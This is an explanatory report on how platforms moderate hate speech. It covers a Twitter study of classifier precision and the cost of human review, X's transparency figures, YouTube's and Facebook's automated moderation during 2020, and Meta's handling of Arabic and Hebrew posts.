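Tweets that all three annotators had recognised as hateful disappeared no more often than those only one had recognised. This is not strong evidence that Twitter neglected even the easy cases, because the groups are small and other data point the other way. According to *Content moderation and welfare*, the registration of a separate experiment, Twitter removed the tweet or its author within a month in 3.6% of cases where most annotators considered the tweet hateful, and in 9.1% where all of them did. A gap of five or six points would be too small to show up reliably among the 103 tweets that all three annotators recognised here.

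Twitter changed owners in the middle of the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the old management, because its moderators stayed for about the first month, when the researchers think most removals happen. They also checked a list of accounts that Musk's company had reinstated, and none of those in their data had posted a tweet labelled hateful.

The study cannot detect anything that Twitter deleted in the ten minutes before the download. To check for such deletions, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing a protected group. They found 90 matches, of which five were genuine calls for violence. Twitter therefore had no complete filter for even the most explicit threats, but the search cannot show how many others it had caught. A simple filter that removed every tweet containing these phrases would have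 worked badly, because 85 of the 90 matches were not genuine calls for violence.

### Why the classifiers ranked well but decided badly

More sophisticated software also made many mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five widely used open-source classifiers in each language, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Perspective did best in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 31% in French to 2% in Turkish, and was 11% in English.

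No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The reason becomes clearer from where the hateful tweets fell when the researchers sorted all tweets by score. On average across the languages, half of them were in the top 3.2%. If a platform deleted that top 3.2%, recall would be 50%, and with 0.29% of tweets hateful,

precision = (0.50 × 0.29%) / 3.2% ≈ 4.5%

If the platform deleted the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets, it would remove half of the hateful ones, along with 21 permitted tweets for each. A higher threshold would not help much, because 38% of the top 0.5% were merely offensive. A lower threshold would be even worse, because only about one in 670 of the remaining tweets was hateful.

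The same scores are very useful to a human reviewer. Someone reading tweets at random would find one hateful tweet in about 345, but someone reading only the highest-scoring 3.2% would find one in 22. A classifier has to be right about each post it deletes, but to sort a review queue it only has to rank hateful posts above most others, which is much easier because most tweets look nothing like hate speech.

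The researchers also gave each tweet to GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, with a written definition of hate speech but no examples. It found much of the hate speech, but only by flagging far too many permitted tweets. It answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust a threshold or use it to rank tweets.

This is a limited test of what language models can do. The definition in the prompt included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators were looking for incitement or direct attacks. This difference may explain some of the model's apparent false positives. The researchers tried only one model with one prompt, and the model saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation. A newer model given the platform's full policy and the preceding replies could do considerably better.

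### The simulated review team

Since the classifiers could sort tweets but not judge them, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and people decide. First, the best classifier for the language gives each tweet a score h between 0 and 1. The system then combines this with e, the number of likes, replies and shares the tweet received in its first ten minutes:

priority = h × log(1 + e)

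A tweet that scores 0.9 and has one interaction gets a priority of 0.62, using natural logarithms. A tweet that scores only 0.3 but has 19 interactions gets 0.90 and goes ahead of it. The logarithm prevents a few viral tweets from taking over the queue. (Deferral rules, by contrast, send reviewers the posts about which software is least certain.)

Reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three of them read every tweet, so the number of tweets the team can review in a day is

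reviewers × 100 × 8 / 3

or about 267 for each reviewer. In the simulation, the team removes every hateful tweet it reads and makes no mistakes. The researchers then add up the early engagement on those tweets and divide it by the early engagement on all hateful tweets. They treat the result as the share of exposure to hate that the team prevents.

The estimate of Twitter's actual capacity uses the number of moderators the company reported for each language in late 2023. It assumes that 31% of their work concerned hate speech, the share of manual decisions that involved hate speech in 2024. With this staff, the simulated system prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, averaged over the six languages with published figures. English, French and German users got meaningful protection, while users of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese got almost none. Twitter cut its workforce after September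 2022, so it probably had more moderators on the day of the tweets than in late 2023.

The researchers calculated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour for reviewers of English tweets and adjusted it for local prices elsewhere, which gave $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic. They expressed costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 worldwide revenue of $5.08 billion. The figures below assume that each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour.

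| Target | Reviewers per tweet | Positions, all eight languages | Cost for English | Cost for German | Cost for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million | 7.9% of revenue |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 2.7% | $4.5 million | 5.5% |

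Preventing exposure to hateful tweets usually takes less work than finding them all, because few of them get much attention. Two-thirds had no engagement after ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the total engagement. A review team that aims to reduce exposure can therefore ignore most hateful tweets, but this doesn't help people targeted by insults that nobody else liked or shared.

At $20 an hour, 1.3% of revenue pays for about 1,130 English-language reviewer positions dedicated to hate speech. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 0.3% to 1.7%. The estimate covers only wages, not managers, training, software or offices.

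### Money or technical limits

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists on the platform because of how companies allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is plausible for English and German, but the cost estimates depend on some generous assumptions.

The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to choose which tweets people review and to measure how much exposure the review prevents. A real system would have this data only after that engagement had happened, so reviewers could prevent only what came later. Quick removal would prevent nearly all the harm from a hateful tweet that gets ten likes in its first ten minutes and 1,000 over the following day, but it would come too late for one that gets most of its likes straight away. The simulation also gives the lowest possible priority to a tweet with no early engagement, and counts no loss if the tweet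 becomes popular an hour later. Early and later engagement are probably correlated, but the 80% depends on how closely.

The assumption that reviewers make no mistakes matters even more. The annotators were trained native speakers, but their majority vote initially identified only 254 of the 423 hateful tweets (60%). If three reviewers decided by majority vote with the same accuracy, and tweets with more engagement were no easier to judge, a team meant to prevent 80% of exposure would prevent about 48%. Hiring more reviewers lets a platform examine more tweets but does not make reviewers agree, though better guidelines and more context could help. Tonneau and colleagues expect errors to be rarer for extreme hate.

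The simulation also does not measure how many permitted tweets a larger review team would wrongly remove. With 21,665 positions, the team would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, at least 5.5 million of them permitted. If reviewers wrongly removed just 1% of those, they would delete about 55,000 permitted tweets every day. The classifiers working alone would delete far more permitted tweets to remove the same amount of hate speech, so the study still gives good reason to prefer human decisions.

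Review also costs less with a better classifier, which places hateful tweets higher in the queue so that reviewers have to read fewer tweets to find them. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total cost because classifiers perform so badly in them. For these languages, a platform could spend money on either reviewers or training data to improve the classifiers.

Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. The maximum under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act is 10% of worldwide turnover, well above the 1.3% cost for English. But a company may never be fined, so if fines were its only concern, paying 1.3% every year would make sense only if it reduced the yearly chance of the maximum fine by at least 13 percentage points. The estimated cost for all eight languages, 7.9% of revenue, also exceeds the 6% limit under the EU's Digital Services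 Act, though no single regulator oversees all of that content.

### Reporting hateful tweets at random

The simulation assumes that removing hateful tweets is worthwhile but does not examine how users respond. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, studied users' responses with Twitter's ordinary reporting tool. According to the trial's registration, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (2021), he sampled users who posted hate speech each day and reported a random half of them for breaking the rule on hateful conduct. Because the reported half was chosen at random, any later difference between the two halves should be due to the reports.

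The reports made Twitter more likely to remove the posts, but did not change how active the authors were afterwards or how likely they were to post hate again. The people the tweets had attacked became more active. Jiménez-Durán's own ProMarket article, *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), puts the increase at 13 minutes a week, or 13%, for users who had received a hateful reply. He found no change in the authors' networks.

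Removal may still deter authors even though the experiment found no effect on them, because Jiménez-Durán randomised the reports, not the removals, and Twitter left most hateful tweets up. If a report raised the chance of removal by five percentage points and each removal halved an author's later hate speech, reported authors would on average post only 2.5% less hate than the others, which would be very hard to detect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this dilution by estimating the effect per deletion, and they did find a deterrent effect on Facebook.

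The same reasoning makes the result for attacked users rather surprising. If the reports raised removals by five points, each removal would have to add more than four hours a week to the victim's time on Twitter to produce an average gain of 13 minutes. The reports may have raised removals by much more than that, or they may also have worked in other ways, such as by leading Twitter to show the replies to fewer people. The estimate could also be too high by chance, since it comes from a subsample.

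If the result holds, protecting the targets of abuse could bring a platform some extra business, but the overall incentive still seems to be against protecting them. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users posted less toxic content themselves, but they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A company that pays for more reviewers may therefore lose advertising revenue as well, which would help explain why Twitter removed so little.

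### What X does now

X now restricts far more hateful posts than it deletes. Its main tool is the restricted-reach label, which leaves a post online but limits how many people see it. X's *DSA Transparency Report* gives figures for the 27 EU countries from April to September. The year is almost certainly 2024, because the report uses the company's old name, Twitter International Unlimited Company, which changed on 1 April 2025 according to BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025).

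| What X did under its hateful-conduct policy | Posts |
|---|---|
| Software found and labelled the post | 271,531 |
| A reviewer labelled it after a user's report | 91,338 |
| A reviewer labelled it on X's own initiative | 20,114 |
| A reviewer removed it after a user's report | 3,017 |
| Software found and removed it | 130 |

Software applied 71% of the labels without human review. When a reviewer decided that a user-reported post broke the rule, the usual outcome was also a label, and only about 3% of those posts were removed. If Tonneau and colleagues repeated their check today, they would count nearly all of these posts as still online. Their study also looked for signs that Twitter was hiding violent hate in 2022, and found that such tweets received no less early engagement than comparable ones.

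X handles notices of illegal content separately, and people process almost all of them. In Germany, it received 33,861 notices of illegal or harmful speech, a category broader than hate speech. It blocked the content in the country or deleted it everywhere in 53% of cases, and the median time to a decision was just over an hour. In France, it acted on 23% of such notices, and the median time to a decision was 5.6 hours. Differences in national law and in the quality of the notices may explain part of this gap.

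X had 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom 1,117 worked mainly in English. In the simulation, English hate speech alone requires about that many, but X's moderators enforce all its rules. Another 69 worked mainly in German, 15 in Spanish and five in Portuguese. X lists no Dutch speakers, although its reviewers labelled more than 13,000 posts in the Netherlands as hateful, some of them presumably in English. X reports only the number of appeals and successful appeals as a measure of error.

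More recent evidence comes mainly from organisations that report posts and record how platforms respond. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, found that X removed about half of the content reported to it, while Facebook and TikTok removed around 60% (*Monitoring Report 2026*, 2026). In the EU's own 2025 monitoring exercise, 41 organisations submitted 3,356 notices (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct*, 2026). The platforms together removed 60.6% of the reported content, down from roughly 64% in 2022 (Szczepanski, *Online Hate Moderation*, 2026).

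These rates are much higher than the 20.4% on Twitter, but they cover only posts that the monitors believed were illegal and reported. Tonneau and colleagues sampled hateful tweets whether or not anyone had reported them.

Since the end of February 2026, the largest platforms have had to publish their EU figures twice a year in a common format, with data from July 2025 onwards, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. This makes it easier to compare X with its competitors, but measuring the hate speech that X misses still requires samples of ordinary posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, which includes giving researchers access to data, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital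 Services Act* (2026).

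## YouTube and Facebook with their reviewers sent home, 2020

In mid-March 2020, Facebook, Google and Twitter announced at almost the same time that they would send their content reviewers home because of the pandemic and rely more on software. More than 30,000 people had been doing this work, according to *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020). The companies said at first that reviewers could not work from home because of concerns about people's data. Facebook later let some of them review from home, but not the most explicit material.

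Without reviewers, a platform must either leave up posts its software can't classify confidently, and miss more violations, or let the software remove them, and take down more posts that broke no rule. YouTube chose to remove more. Facebook gave its remaining reviewers the most severe cases and largely stopped reviewing appeals, while its software found far more hate speech than before.

### YouTube's wider net

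YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. Its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When most reviewers went home, the company could have limited removals to videos the remaining reviewers had checked, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it decided to remove many videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rule.

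YouTube removed videos most aggressively in the areas of violent extremism and child safety. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy there, and removals more than tripled. The videos it removed to protect children included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

During the pandemic, YouTube tried to limit the damage to uploaders by issuing no strike for a video removed without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that YouTube removes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. YouTube also kept appeals open and assigned extra staff to them.

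The counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, except for the exact number of appeals, which comes from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
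| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals rose in line with removals, but the share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed doubled to 49%. If it was right to reinstate those videos, at least 1.4% of its removals in the second quarter were mistakes. The true share was probably much higher, because about 97% of removals led to no appeal, but probably still well below 49%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The suspension of strikes may have strengthened this tendency, since uploaders who faced no penalty had less reason to appeal a weak case. Part of the rise in the reversal rate could therefore reflect a change in who appealed. However, YouTube said that its systems were in some cases less accurate than human reviewers.

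The first quarter is also a poor baseline. YouTube removed about two million fewer videos than normal that quarter, according to WARC, a marketing research company. The second-quarter total was about 40% higher than in a normal quarter, when YouTube removes about 8.1 million videos. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives a figure of 8,988,500 for the second quarter of 2019, so the increase from a year earlier was only 27%.

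### Little of YouTube's increase was hate speech

YouTube removed 3.8 million videos in the second quarter for child safety, 3.2 million as spam and 1.7 million for nudity, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Social Media Today reported that YouTube removed about 80,000 videos, 0.7% of the total, as hateful or abusive.

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, gave a first-quarter figure of more than 100,000 videos in *My mid-year update to the YouTube community*, but it covers both hate and harassment, so an exact comparison is not possible. Even if YouTube had removed no hateful videos that quarter, the 80,000 would explain only 1.5% of the increase in removals.

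Some hateful videos may be missing from that count. When a video breaks several rules, YouTube's reviewers record only the most severe violation, so a video that insults a minority and praises a terrorist group might count as violent extremism. Removals in that category rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

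The more likely explanation is that YouTube still left most hate-speech decisions to people. Google's *How YouTube evolves and enforces its policies* describes software that detects potentially hateful videos "to send for human review". If YouTube still worked this way in 2020, the shortage of reviewers would have limited how many hateful videos it could remove. The doubled reversal rate is therefore mainly evidence about automatic removal under other rules. Hate speech depends so much on context that software might have done worse on it, but YouTube's totals cannot show whether it did.

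### More action against hate speech at Facebook, less against self-harm

Facebook assigned its remaining reviewers to the content that could do the most harm, especially posts about suicide and self-injury and posts exploiting children, according to Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Even so, the number of self-harm items Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reported. The pandemic may not explain all of this drop, because the number had already fallen from 5 million at the end of 2019. On Instagram, the drop was from 1.3 million to 275,000.

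Actions against hate speech, by contrast, more than doubled on Facebook and rose from 808,900 to 3.3 million on Instagram, where the proactive rate went from 45% to 84%. In the first quarter, Instagram's software therefore found about 364,000 hateful items before users reported them, and in the second it found 2.8 million, more than seven times as many. Rosen credited improved detection in English and Spanish on Instagram and in several more languages on Facebook, including Arabic and Burmese.

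Facebook was willing to use software against hate speech on a much larger scale than YouTube, which apparently went on sending most hateful videos to human reviewers. The usual contrast between a strict YouTube and a more cautious Facebook is therefore misleading for hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters in May that Facebook had less human review and would "unfortunately expect to make more mistakes", according to Fortune's *Facebook removes 10 million hate speech posts* (2020).

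### Errors that nobody could appeal

Facebook's published figures seem to show that hate-speech appeals fell. Users appealed 1.2 million decisions on Facebook in the first quarter of 2020 and 29,900 in the second, according to ADL's *Facebook’s Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact of Hate* (2020). On Instagram, appeals fell from 61,700 to zero, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). The ADL was puzzled because it expected appeals to grow with removals. If Facebook users had appealed the same share of removals as in the first quarter, they would have filed about 2.8 million appeals in the second.

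With its reviewers sent home in 2020, Facebook mostly stopped accepting appeals. It disclosed in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020) that it had been unable to offer them consistently for seven weeks. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook distinguished between a "Request Review" button, which asks for a new decision, and a "Disagree with Decision" button, which only gives feedback. It told users who disagreed during the pandemic that it would monitor their feedback but "likely won't review content a second time".

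The number of posts that a platform restores on appeal is a product of several things:

posts restored on appeal = wrongful removals × share of their authors who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If nobody can appeal, no posts are restored on appeal, however many mistakes the platform makes. EFF found an example in Instagram's enforcement against child nudity and exploitation. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about one million images and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. If its rate of error and correction had stayed the same, it would have restored roughly 8,000.

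For hate speech on Facebook, restored posts did not disappear altogether, because the company also restores posts that nobody has appealed.

| Hate speech on Facebook, 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items Facebook acted on | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Appeals | 1.2 million | 29,900 | 41,000 |
| Items restored without an appeal | 59,100 | 145,800 | 232,400 |

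Facebook restored 63,600 items after appeals in the first quarter, but apparently only about 11,000 in the second. These restores fell from 0.7% of the items it acted on to about 0.05%, while restores without an appeal stayed at 0.6%. The whole decline in total restores, from about 1.3% to 0.7%, therefore came from restores after appeals, so it is not good evidence that Facebook became nearly twice as accurate just after losing its reviewers.

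The number of posts restored without an appeal is a poor substitute measure, because it depends on how hard a company looks for its own mistakes. Meta's *Restored content* (2022) explains that when the company has wrongly removed many copies of a post, one successful appeal is enough to restore all of them, so a single correction can add thousands to the count. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rule, none of them after an appeal. It also looked at many of the cases where users had pressed the "disagree" button and restored some of those posts, which it may have counted as restored without an appeal.

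YouTube's reinstatements quadrupled in the same months, which made it look much less accurate than Facebook. Some of its decisions may well have been worse, but YouTube also kept an appeals process that could find its errors.

### The return to human review

In September 2020, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers (Tubefilter, 2020). He acknowledged that a significant proportion of the extra videos removed had broken no rules. In the interview, reprinted in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020), Mohan said that software was good at finding videos that might be harmful and at quickly removing clear cases, but often much worse at deciding what should be removed. He named hate speech as one of the areas where people make more nuanced decisions.

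Human review takes time, however, and a video that breaks the rules can be seen while it waits for a reviewer. Mohan said that more than half of the videos removed in the second quarter had no views, though Axios put the share at 42%. Removal before anyone sees a video prevents all the harm from one that breaks the rules, but it also means that a permitted video removed by mistake never reaches an audience.

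Facebook's reviewers also began to return, which gives a rough check on what their absence had caused. Instagram's actions against self-harm rose from 277,400 in the second quarter back to 1.3 million in the third, according to Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, as expected if the missing reviewers had caused the earlier drop. Hate-speech actions on Facebook barely changed, at 22.1 million, but should have fallen at least a little if the shortage of reviewers had caused the spring jump. This supports Rosen's claim that better detection caused the jump, although Facebook was still short of reviewers and could also have kept lower thresholds in place.

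Losing reviewers also affected Facebook's detection software and its measurements. In the third quarter, Facebook acted on fewer posts selling drugs and firearms because a change in the amount of manual review had temporarily made its detection less accurate, according to the Japanese edition of its enforcement report, *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2020). With fewer people to label samples, Facebook could not estimate prevalence for some policies in the second quarter, and it published no estimate for hate speech until the third. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether users saw less hate speech when Facebook's removals more than doubled.

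### What changed besides the reviewers

The YouTube figures are fairly convincing evidence that a platform makes more wrongful removals if it drops human review and lets software act on doubtful cases. They do not show that losing reviewers must have this effect, since YouTube could have raised its thresholds and removed only the clearest violations. Its main error would then have been leaving harmful videos up. Something like this may have happened on Twitter in France, where campaigners against racism and antisemitism counted over 40% more hate speech and said that the platform removed less than 12% of those posts. These figures are only a rough indication, because Scott and Kayali, who reported them, do not describe how the campaigners chose the posts.

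The posts also changed. The spring lockdowns and the large protests against racism that began in the United States at the end of May probably affected how much hate speech people wrote, and how much legitimate anger about racism the classifiers had to distinguish from it. Other changes came too late to explain the second-quarter figures but complicate comparisons with later ones. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook in July, according to Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020), and in August the company extended its rule to some implicit forms of hate speech, such as depictions of blackface.

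Neither company published a test that isolated the effect of human review. Such a test would have had to assign flagged posts at random to reviewers or to software, under the same thresholds, and have experts check both groups. The error rates also come from 2020 classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well the language models that Meta has since begun to replace reviewers with would perform.

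EFF had urged companies to make the shift to automation temporary, but some of its effects lasted. At Facebook, for example, some user reports still went unreviewed in 2023, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). By July 2026, EFF's York and McSherry (2026) had published an article titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

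## Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms, 2021–2023

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem escalated into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil-society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinians' posts, and that antisemitism and incitement were spreading on its platforms. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, recommended an independent review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and network of companies, and BSR (2022) published it in September 2022.

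BSR found that in Israel and Palestine, Meta wrongly removed more content per Arabic speaker than per Hebrew speaker, and seemed to leave up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta made both errors in both languages, also missing Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis and wrongly restricting some Israeli accounts. BSR found no evidence that Meta's staff intended to favour either side.

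Many of the errors involved Meta's incitement rule and its dangerous-organisations rule, which banned praise of Hamas, rather than its hate-speech rule. The review is still relevant to hate speech because the weaknesses it describes in Meta's classifiers and reviewers would affect any rule that depends on a post's meaning.

### A classifier for only one language

In May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Its software could search Arabic posts before anyone complained, while hostile speech in Hebrew was more likely to stay up until a user reported it. BSR found that proactive detection was much more common in Arabic, and attributed this largely to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, which partly follows American terrorist lists.

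The lack of a Hebrew classifier helps explain both kinds of error. Without one, a platform cannot automatically detect hateful posts, but it also cannot automatically flag permitted ones by mistake. Hebrew speakers were therefore less protected from hostile posts in their language and less likely to have their own posts wrongly removed.

BSR's comparison was per user, which depends on more than accuracy:

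wrongful removals per user = permitted posts per user × share of permitted posts that Meta removes

BSR could show that Arabic speakers bore more of Meta's mistakes than Hebrew speakers, but not how much more likely Meta was to misjudge a given Arabic post. It adjusted for the number of speakers but had no data on how often each group broke the rules. If Arabic speakers had posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers during the fighting, they would have had twice as many posts wrongly removed even if the software were equally accurate in both languages.

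Hebrew posts also had fewer people to review them, because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Facebook had similar gaps in India, where its moderators did not flag anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group because the company lacked reviewers and filters for Hindi and Bengali, according to internal documents described in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

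### Reviewers who may not know the dialect

Spoken Arabic varies widely between countries, and people often write social media posts as they speak. A Moroccan reviewer might misread a Palestinian idiom as a threat, or miss an insult that a Palestinian would recognise. Slurs vary too, which mattered in an Oversight Board case on reclaimed Arabic slurs. BSR suspected that Meta had not always sent Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, but listed this only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

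Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so reviewers' misreadings could also have affected the classifiers. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, for this reason and because the dialect is less common. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were likely to understand the words and the context.

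Researchers had already found a similar problem in English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in classifiers they trained on five sets of tweets. The annotator experiment is especially relevant to Meta because it suggests that better-informed reviewers could prevent some errors before a classifier learns them.

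Those models are now old, but large differences between languages seem to remain. In newer tests by Tonneau and colleagues, classifiers did far worse in Turkish than in French. A figure for Arabic as a whole can also hide differences between dialects. If a tenth of permitted Arabic posts are in Palestinian Arabic, and a model wrongly flags 3% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is only 1.2%.

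BSR recommended that Meta improve its routing of Arabic posts by dialect and consider a classifier for particular dialects. Routing requires enough reviewers who know each dialect and a way to identify it, which is difficult for a three-word comment. Meta's caseload rose up to tenfold on peak days in May 2021, and its staff told BSR that it had too few reviewers in both Arabic and Hebrew. Sending Palestinian Arabic posts only to reviewers who knew the dialect would probably have made decisions more accurate but slower.

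In 2021, Meta also gave users strikes for posts it had removed by mistake. The strikes made their other posts less visible and remained if the users did not appeal. One of the most serious errors was made by a worker at an outsourced provider, not a classifier. The worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta's search then hid the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

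### Lower thresholds in October 2023

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*, reported that Meta made its automatic filters stricter. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful if its software rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% in much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. US senator Elizabeth Warren cited the newspaper's figures in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December.

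The thresholds for hiding comments depended on users' location, not their language, so a comment in English from Ramallah would also have faced the 25% threshold. Meta separately told the Oversight Board that it had lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under several rules, including the one on hate speech, according to the Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. Meta later confirmed that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram, according to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, but the exact percentages come from the *Journal*'s reporting.

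To see what such a change does, suppose that users post a million comments, 4,000 of them hateful, and that the software's scores are accurate, meaning that about 30% of comments scoring 30% are hateful. The figures below are invented but consistent with that assumption.

| Threshold for hiding | Hateful comments hidden | Permitted comments hidden | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 23% |
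| 40% | 2,100 | 900 | 70% | 53% |
| 25% | 3,060 | 2,940 | 51% | 77% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% hides more than three times as many hateful comments, but 29 times as many permitted ones. The final step, from 40% to 25%, hides another 960 hateful comments and another 2,040 permitted ones, or about two permitted comments for each hateful one.

A classifier that is less accurate in the dialect would hide more permitted comments for each hateful one. If only 15% of the 3,000 comments scoring between 25% and 40% were hateful, the final step would hide 2,550 permitted comments to catch 450 hateful ones, a ratio of nearly six to one.

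### Whether more hate justified a lower threshold

Meta's spokesperson said the company needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to achieve the same results as elsewhere because more comments from there broke the rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The 40% threshold had reduced violent content in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but much less in the Palestinian territories.

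There is a reasonable statistical argument for this. A classifier's scores depend on how common hate speech was in its training data, so they can be too low when hate speech suddenly becomes more common. If the classifier still distinguishes hateful from permitted comments as well as before, the correction for any score is

new odds = old odds × increase in the ratio of hateful to permitted comments

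A score of 40% means that the odds of a comment being hateful are 2 to 3. If the ratio of hateful to permitted comments rose fivefold, those odds would become 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. Comments at the 40% threshold would then be almost as likely to be hateful as comments at the usual 80% threshold were before the increase. A comment with a score of 25% would have a 63% probability of being hateful.

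This argument holds only if hateful comments increased faster than permitted ones. Ynetnews reported a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but that would not justify a lower threshold if the hateful share stayed the same. The argument also depends on the classifier working properly in Palestinian Arabic, which BSR had doubted a year earlier. War also changes permitted speech, and a classifier could easily misclassify grief or anger about a bombing as hostility.

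Meta aimed to reduce hateful comments to the level in other regions. With an imperfect classifier, giving readers this equal protection could mean hiding a larger share of permitted comments by Palestinians than by other users. According to the BBC, one Meta engineer warned internally that the change might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

Lower thresholds produce more doubtful decisions, which makes human review more important. But the Oversight Board found that software both removed an Instagram video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal. The board overturned the removal and said that Meta's lower threshold for graphic content might have contributed to it. It also overturned the removal of a video of an Israeli hostage, which a Facebook user had posted to condemn the kidnapping.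 Meta did not issue account strikes when it automatically removed videos that matched ones its staff had already judged, so those users did not face the lasting penalties that BSR had described in 2021.

### What Human Rights Watch collected

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch posted a request in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok for evidence of censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It asked users for screenshots, any notice from the platform and the result of any appeal. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports and excluded those that had too little evidence or involved posts that could count as incitement. In *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), the organisation reported 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram from more than 60 countries. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine.

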